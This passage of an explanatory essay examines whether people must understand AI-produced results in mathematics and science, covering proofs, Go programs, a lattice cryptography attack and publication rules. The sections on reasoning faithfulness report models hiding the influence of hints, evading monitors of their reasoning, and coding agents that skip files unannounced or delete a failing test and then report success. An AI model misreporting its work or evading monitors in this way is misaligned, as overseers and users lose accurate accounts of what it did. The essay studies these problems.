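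They also suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system at the Korean university KAIST. Their solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model trained in a game like OpenAI's scored only 22.3%.

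This is encouraging, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The single model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been a major cause of its low score. They observed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and better organised, but they used small, old models and did not ask people to check the results. They call a rewrite "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the original, as 99.8% did, but such a rewrite could still give completely different reasons.

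More capable models do not always write more clearly. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of the two models complained of confusing responses, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the models still had room to improve.

### Does the stated reasoning match what the model did?

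Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Even a clear, sensible chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what produced the result.

In a standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. A faithful chain of thought would mention the professor's opinion, while an unfaithful one might derive C as though the remark weren't there. If a hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 140 of those cases, its faithfulness score is 70%.

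According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found faithfulness scores as low as 25% for some kinds of hint when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, using six kinds of hint. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning, but 82.6% with a method based partly on matching text patterns. For hints about somebody's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The choice of grader can evidently change a score a lot, so the higher figures from 2026 are not good evidence that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in the later one, which is within the range Anthropic found.

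Models also mentioned hints in their chain of thought and then left them out of the final answer. *Lie to Me* measured this only by searching for keywords, so how often it happened is uncertain. But a scientist who reads only the final answer could miss an influence that the model mentioned in its chain of thought.

Hints are a rather artificial test. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing much, so part of its chain of thought may have no effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work from 2026 that found some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. A model working out a long proof probably needs its written steps to finish it, so they are less likely to be irrelevant.

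Newer models seem to have more control over what they write, which is less reassuring. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors in some tests, according to the system card summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These tests look for hidden misbehaviour, so they don't show how often the models misreport ordinary scientific reasoning.

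The more practical worry for a scientist who has given an AI agent a long task is whether its report describes the work it did. An analysis that leaves out a file the agent couldn't open, without saying so, may look exactly like a complete one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced in November 2026 that both models had performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

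Other companies' agents have similar faults. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' reports with records of which files they had opened. In two thirds of runs, the agent skipped some files, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user, so slightly more than half of all reports were misleading. Agents that skipped files without telling the user missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that opened every file.

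Serious cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. That figure excludes milder omissions, which the other study counted. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The deletion appeared in its chain of thought but not in its summary for the user.

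### How a result was found and why it is true

An AI system can misreport how it found a result and still correctly explain why the result is true. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the 1. The network had not used that method, but the method does show why the answer is 95, and anyone can check it.

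Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between explainability and legibility, either of which is possible without the other. An explanation describes how a model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right. A legible solution lets a reader check the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

In mathematics, people mostly need to know why a result is true. Readers of the Riemann proof want to know why a chain of theta lifts gives a bound of the right height, and they can check any explanation against the proof. If Claude had made up its account of how it thought of the chain, the theorem would still be true and the explanation would be just as useful, but the false account could mislead people who want to learn how to make such discoveries themselves. A correct explanation doesn't always provide understanding either, because a proof can justify every line without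 conveying the idea, in prose so smooth that readers can't tell which step was hard.

In experimental science, how a system found a result is often part of the evidence for it. As with the reruns in Epoch AI's test, a sound analysis of a drug trial is much weaker evidence if an AI agent tried many analyses and reported only the best. A reader can't detect this by checking the reported calculation, so a false account of the process makes the justification itself unreliable.

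Scientists can consult logs of the agent's work to see how many analyses it tried, as Smyth and colleagues did, so they don't have to rely on the agent's own account. The logs don't show what happened inside the model, but for most scientific claims, the number of analyses matters more than whether the chain of thought is faithful.

### What Go players learned from moves alone

People can also learn from an AI system that explains nothing. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. These estimates required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

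Players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had made before in the recorded games, and this novelty became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. The study compares periods, so other changes in how professionals train could have contributed, but the programs are the most obvious explanation.

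It is less clear whether the players understood their better moves. A player who memorises the program's top-rated move scores as well on the study's measure as one who knows why the move is good. A copied move could also count as novel if no professional had played it before. But memorisation is of limited use in Go, because the opponent soon does something unexpected, and a player who doesn't know the purpose of a memorised move is then likely to make a mistake.

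The later AlphaZero study is better evidence that moves alone can teach something general, because the grandmasters improved on new positions. But the study had no control group, so nobody can be sure why they improved. Researchers could test whether players understand a move or only imitate it by changing a position slightly so that the program's famous move becomes a mistake, then asking players whether they would still play it and why. A player who had only memorised the move would probably still play it.

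Go players have one advantage over people who simply receive an answer: with a program on their own computer, they can try a different move and see how that changes its estimate of who will win. This lets them keep asking Woodward's question of what would have happened had things been different. It works because Go programs judge alternative moves well. The same approach could mislead a biologist using AlphaFold 3, which often misses the effects of mutations.

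## Whether human understanding should be required

Professional Go players make better decisions because of programs that don't explain their moves, and hardly anyone thinks the players should have waited to learn from the programs until somebody worked out the reasons. People disagree more when the result is a theorem, a drug or a change to an AI system. Some think a result isn't finished, or that nobody should publish or rely on it, until a person understands it. Others think a reliable check is enough.

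People may value understanding for its own sake, as they value being able to play the piano even though recordings exist. They may also want it because it lets them use a result safely, make further discoveries or keep control of AI systems. If understanding is only a means to such ends, something else, such as a better test, might replace it. Nothing can replace it if it is good in itself, but people still have to weigh it against other goods, such as a treatment that works.

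### Is an unexplained answer a solution?

De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI did not really solve the Navier–Stokes problem, although OpenAI's answer came with a formal proof, because a solution must also contain ideas that mathematicians can understand and use. They compare the answer to "42", which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything, though OpenAI supplied much more than that. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the problem, itself says a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

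The dispute is partly about whether to call a machine's proof a solution or an answer. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, both sides could agree that it was true and that people didn't yet fully know why. But the choice of word may affect what mathematicians reward, and how many of them keep trying to understand why a result is true after a machine has proved it.

*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes theorems as only the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding as its product. Funders pay for theorems and papers because they can count them, while each reader has to rebuild the understanding. On this view, requiring understanding adds no condition to mathematics, because understanding is already its purpose. The argument is persuasive for pure mathematics, where most theorems have no immediate use, but much less so for a cancer drug, since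 patients want to get better whether or not anyone can explain their recovery.

*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) concludes that mathematicians should not use AI at all. Weinreich thinks people understand an argument properly only by writing it themselves, so studying a machine's proof afterwards is a poor substitute. Most mathematicians probably know their own papers best, but they learn most of their subject from other people's proofs. Several number theorists also wrote new proofs of the August result about the zeta function's zeros after Claude had helped to find the first one.

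### Can an answer spoil a problem?

In early September 2026, days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao warned that an AI-generated answer could ruin the Navier–Stokes problem "as a source of further advances". echai.ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* collects his posts. Weather forecasters and engineers did not need the answer, because their simulations already worked well. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would invent while trying to solve it. In Tao's scenario, a company runs an enormous search in private and publishes only the answer, which adds almost nothing to mathematics.

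Tao also retold a real discovery as if today's AI companies had existed at the time. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes at most 70 million apart. James Maynard and others found better methods, and mathematicians soon reduced the bound to 246. In Tao's version, Zhang remains an adjunct lecturer and Maynard leaves the field. Tao compares open problems from before AI to steel made before the first atomic explosions, which is valuable because nobody can make more of it. He suggests that mathematicians may have to put some kinds of problem off limits to automated solvers.

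This argument gives more support to limiting which problems AI companies try to solve than to requiring human understanding. If an early answer removes people's motivation to invent methods, a good explanation published later won't restore it. But limits would be hard to enforce, since anyone with access to a strong model could attempt the problem.

The Navier–Stokes case is mixed evidence so far. Scientific American reported Tristan Buckmaster's account that OpenAI had focused on "forcing", an often-ignored part of the official problem that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. The more natural question, without that force, was still open until Alpöge and Buckmaster answered it in November, so the first answer didn't end research on the subject. But they also relied heavily on AI, so their result doesn't show that people will keep inventing methods themselves.

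### Intellectual debt

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in 2019 that people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer without knowing why it works. They get the benefit now and have to find the explanation later, or deal with the consequences of not having it. A single unexplained answer may do little harm, but Zittrain worries more about many accumulating and interacting.

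When nobody knows why discoveries work, the number of interactions to test can grow much faster than the number of discoveries. For example, doctors who know how two drugs work can often predict whether combining them is dangerous. Otherwise, somebody has to test the pair or wait for patients to become ill. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, but 1,000 drugs make 499,500, and some patients take more than two at once.

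One of Zittrain's examples is a pair of booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs drove the price of a book about flies above $23 million in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other used a multiplier of about 1.27. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. Each seller presumably understood their own rule, which would have been harmless against a fixed price. Understanding every part separately may therefore not be enough, and requiring an explanation for each result would not have prevented the price increase.

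The argument from intellectual debt treats understanding only as a means, and the argument's strength depends on the kind of result. It is weakest for theorems, because true theorems can't combine to imply something false. A thousand checked but unexplained theorems are therefore as safe to reason from as one, provided their formal statements mean what people think they mean. The argument is much stronger when scientists feed one model's predictions into another. Each model may be accurate on the kind of data its developers tested, but the second model's data may not have included the kinds of mistakes the first makes.

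### Using a result first and explaining it later

Doctors have often used drugs before anyone knew how they worked. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane explained how it reduces pain and inflammation in 1971. If regulators had insisted on an explanation, patients would have waited more than 70 years for the drug.

A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths, so the trial was a better guide to treatment than the incomplete theory.

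However, trials reveal only what researchers look for. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 and harmed more than 10,000 babies because nobody had properly tested its effects in pregnancy. A rule requiring a full explanation of how a drug works would have kept it off the market, but would also have blocked aspirin. Better testing would have caught the problem with far less loss of useful drugs. In 2010, far too late to prevent the harm, researchers identified a protein that thalidomide attaches to, and chemists have since used that knowledge to design drugs that make cells destroy chosen proteins.

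People can use a checked theorem immediately with even less risk. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof of the hypothesis confirmed them all at once. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. The test tries a series of numbers called bases, and Eric Bach later showed that every number *n* that isn't prime fails for some base up to 2(ln *n*)². For a 1,024-bit number, that means trying about a million bases. Alpöge and Claude proved the generalised form too, so the test is now certain to be right, and a programmer can use it without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

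Programmers will gain little from the Riemann proof, though. Primality tests with a few dozen random bases are already almost never wrong, and since 2002 mathematicians have had another fast test that doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. Delaying the proof until somebody could explain it would have done the public very little harm, whereas people can die when a good drug is delayed. The objection that waiting for understanding delays benefits is therefore weakest in pure mathematics, which is also the field with the best case for valuing understanding for its own sake.

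### Could machines understand for us?

If understanding is a set of abilities, an AI system could have it, and people could consult the system whenever they needed an explanation. Collas leaves open whether machines could understand in this way.

Weinreich objects that mathematicians who only pass proofs from one AI system to another that explains them will be like a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. The novice is certain to win one game and lose the other, or to draw both, without knowing anything about good play. For example, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when certain equations can be reversed. People can check the counterexample by hand, but Tao's published explanation of it reported ideas he had obtained from AI. The comparison seems unfair to Tao's readers, because anyone who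 follows the explanation understands more about the counterexample than before, whoever first thought of the ideas.

If understanding is a good in itself, a machine's understanding can't replace a person's, just as a recording of a piece can't replace being able to play it. If understanding is valued as a means to further discoveries, a machine's could be a good substitute. For example, Axiom Math extended the method behind the Riemann proof to new cases within ten days, when people could still explain only part of it.

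Relying on machines to use results safely or to keep control is riskier, because people need to trust the system's answers and keep access to it. Collas notes that anyone can check a proof without the permission of whoever produced it. People who need a company's model to explain the proof don't have that independence. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) warns that AI companies are gaining power over science and calls for democratic oversight. It also says no mathematician can be fully certain that the proof is correct. The Lean checks largely answered that objection by the next day, but they did not address the companies' power.

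### A checked attack on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. This encryption relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice these standards use, while the other three support the security of lattice systems. All the proofs have Lean versions.

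Rumours spread that no encryption was safe. Lean had confirmed the theorem about the attack, but officials and companies wanted to know whether any system in use was in danger. The answer depended on the details of the standards, so they needed cryptographers to tell them.

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the lattices in these standards are made of *k* blocks of size *n*. Leaving out some smaller factors, the attack takes roughly this many steps:

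*n*^(*c* log *n*), where *c* depends on *k*

Both standards use *n* = 256. The formula describes how the number of operations grows with *n*, but the actual number at *n* = 256 depends heavily on *c* and the factors left out. Assuming that *c* is 1 and using logarithms to base 2 gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which would wrongly suggest that the standards can be broken, since a large organisation could run that many ordinary computing steps. The panel estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack's advantage also appears as *n* grows, whereas the standards reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping *n* fixed.

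On 3 December NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations already using them to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a hurried change than by waiting. An organisation that had acted on the theorem alone could therefore have made itself less safe.

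Lean also can't check whether a formal theorem means what the written paper says. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that only AI models had compared the two for these papers. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about earlier Anthropic results, notes that this comparison often needs human experts. The post contrasts such proofs with an attack that takes a few hours to run on a weakened version of a scheme called HAWK. Anyone can run the attack code and see whether it recovers the secret keys, so people can confirm that the attack works without understanding it.

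The cryptographers had to understand what the attack depended on and how the standards were built, but did not need to understand every idea in the proof. They also used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need. They expect people to improve the attack soon, but don't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. Predicting that would take a deeper understanding of why the structure of these lattices helps an attacker.

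The panel also recommended precautions that work without an answer to that question. Organisations can choose the highest security level each application supports, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems that can quickly replace a broken scheme. These precautions also help with intellectual debt, because they limit the damage from failures that nobody can predict.

Waiting until people fully understood the attack would have delayed a useful warning from Anthropic. Sharing the results with experts first was a better compromise, although it did not prevent confusion. Two days after the papers appeared, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to new encryption. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency was responding to separate weaknesses found by researchers at Anthropic and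 OpenAI, but that some news coverage presented the two stories together.

### When the research is about AI

People who stop understanding research on AI may lose some of their ability to oversee it. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. If the same number of people examine each improvement, they now have about half as long to do it.

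METR measured the speed of progress, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic's researchers no longer understand their own work. Secrecy, like complexity, can keep people from understanding research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers, so outsiders are in a worse position to understand the work than Anthropic's researchers are.

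Suppose an AI agent finds a change to training that raises a model's test scores. If researchers know why it works, they can look for side effects, such as whether the change also rewards the model for hiding its mistakes. Otherwise they have to rely on tests, which cover only the situations that somebody thought of. The improvement may also be a fluke, like those that models found by rerunning experiments in Epoch AI's test. If the improved model does the next round of research, an unnoticed fault can affect its successors.

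Understanding matters here mainly as a means of control and less for its own sake, so it would make sense to require explanations selectively. Engineers can check a faster version of a program by comparing its output with the old version's, so they may not need to know why it is faster. But a change to what a model is rewarded for, or to the tests used to decide whether it is safe to release, deserves an explanation before anyone adopts it.

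### What the rules would do with the Riemann proof

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, and was published in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union backs its 23 recommendations. Tao quotes several that apply to authors, who should disclose the tools they used, provide formal proofs where feasible, and credit earlier work properly. People, not tools, should hold credit and responsibility for a result. None of these requires the author to understand the proof. Alpöge met most of them, since he named Claude, released the Lean code and answered for the result under his own name. It is harder to judge whether he credited earlier work properly, because he released the code without a paper.

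Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. The essay opens with its own disclosure, which mentions using AI to recall words. Such statements help readers decide what to check, but an author who discloses all AI use may still understand very little of the work.

Tao goes further, suggesting that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show that they can give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Alpöge had yet to master much of the mathematics around the Riemann proof when he released it, so he would probably have failed this test, and a journal that used it would have asked him to resubmit later.

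This test works better as a condition for journal publication than for posting a result. If it had stopped Alpöge from posting his code, other mathematicians could not have shortened the proof or started explaining it within days. Tao also leaves unclear what should happen if the authors never manage to give the talk but someone else, such as Jack Thorne, does.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an advisory group of leading mathematicians, similarly describes the profession's traditional norm as requiring authors to understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. After receiving more than 600 replies to a survey, the group recommended that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and release any significant results responsibly. The Riemann proof met the traditional norm only in part,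 since Alpöge took responsibility for an argument he did not yet fully understand.

Weinreich proposes that journals replace authorship with "co-ownership". Anyone who could demonstrate an authoritative understanding of a result could become a co-owner, even years after its publication. The Riemann proof might have had no owners at first and gained them as people learned it. This would reward the work of explanation, but Weinreich accepts that it would take a lot of time, because testing someone's understanding of a whole paper can take as long as a graduate course.

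Existing rules mostly concern responsibility. Since 2023, arXiv has held authors responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it, and has barred them from listing an AI tool as an author. *Nature* adopted a similar rule on authorship that year. Alpöge could write a paper about the proof that satisfied both rules before he understood the whole proof, because a person can take responsibility for an argument without being able to explain it.

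After the dispute over the Kepler conjecture, the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had a policy of considering computer proofs for exceptionally important results. Referees would check the human part in the usual way and examine how the authors had guarded against errors in the computer part, without necessarily checking every line. The Riemann proof would do very well on protection against computer errors. But Alpöge released almost no human part, so referees would have had to wait for him or somebody else to write one.

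The Clay Mathematics Institute can't award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis yet. Its rules, revised in 2018, require that a solution appear in a respected refereed outlet, that two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the proof the day it was released, the institute could not have awarded the prize before November 2028. The two-year wait gives people time to look for an explanation, but the rules don't separately require understanding. Mathematicians accepted the proof as correct almost immediately, so a proof could meet the acceptance condition without giving the understanding that the institute says it wants.

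The only Millennium Prize awarded before AI solved these problems was for a proof that other people had to explain. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 in three very condensed papers, and several teams spent years writing out the details. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it.
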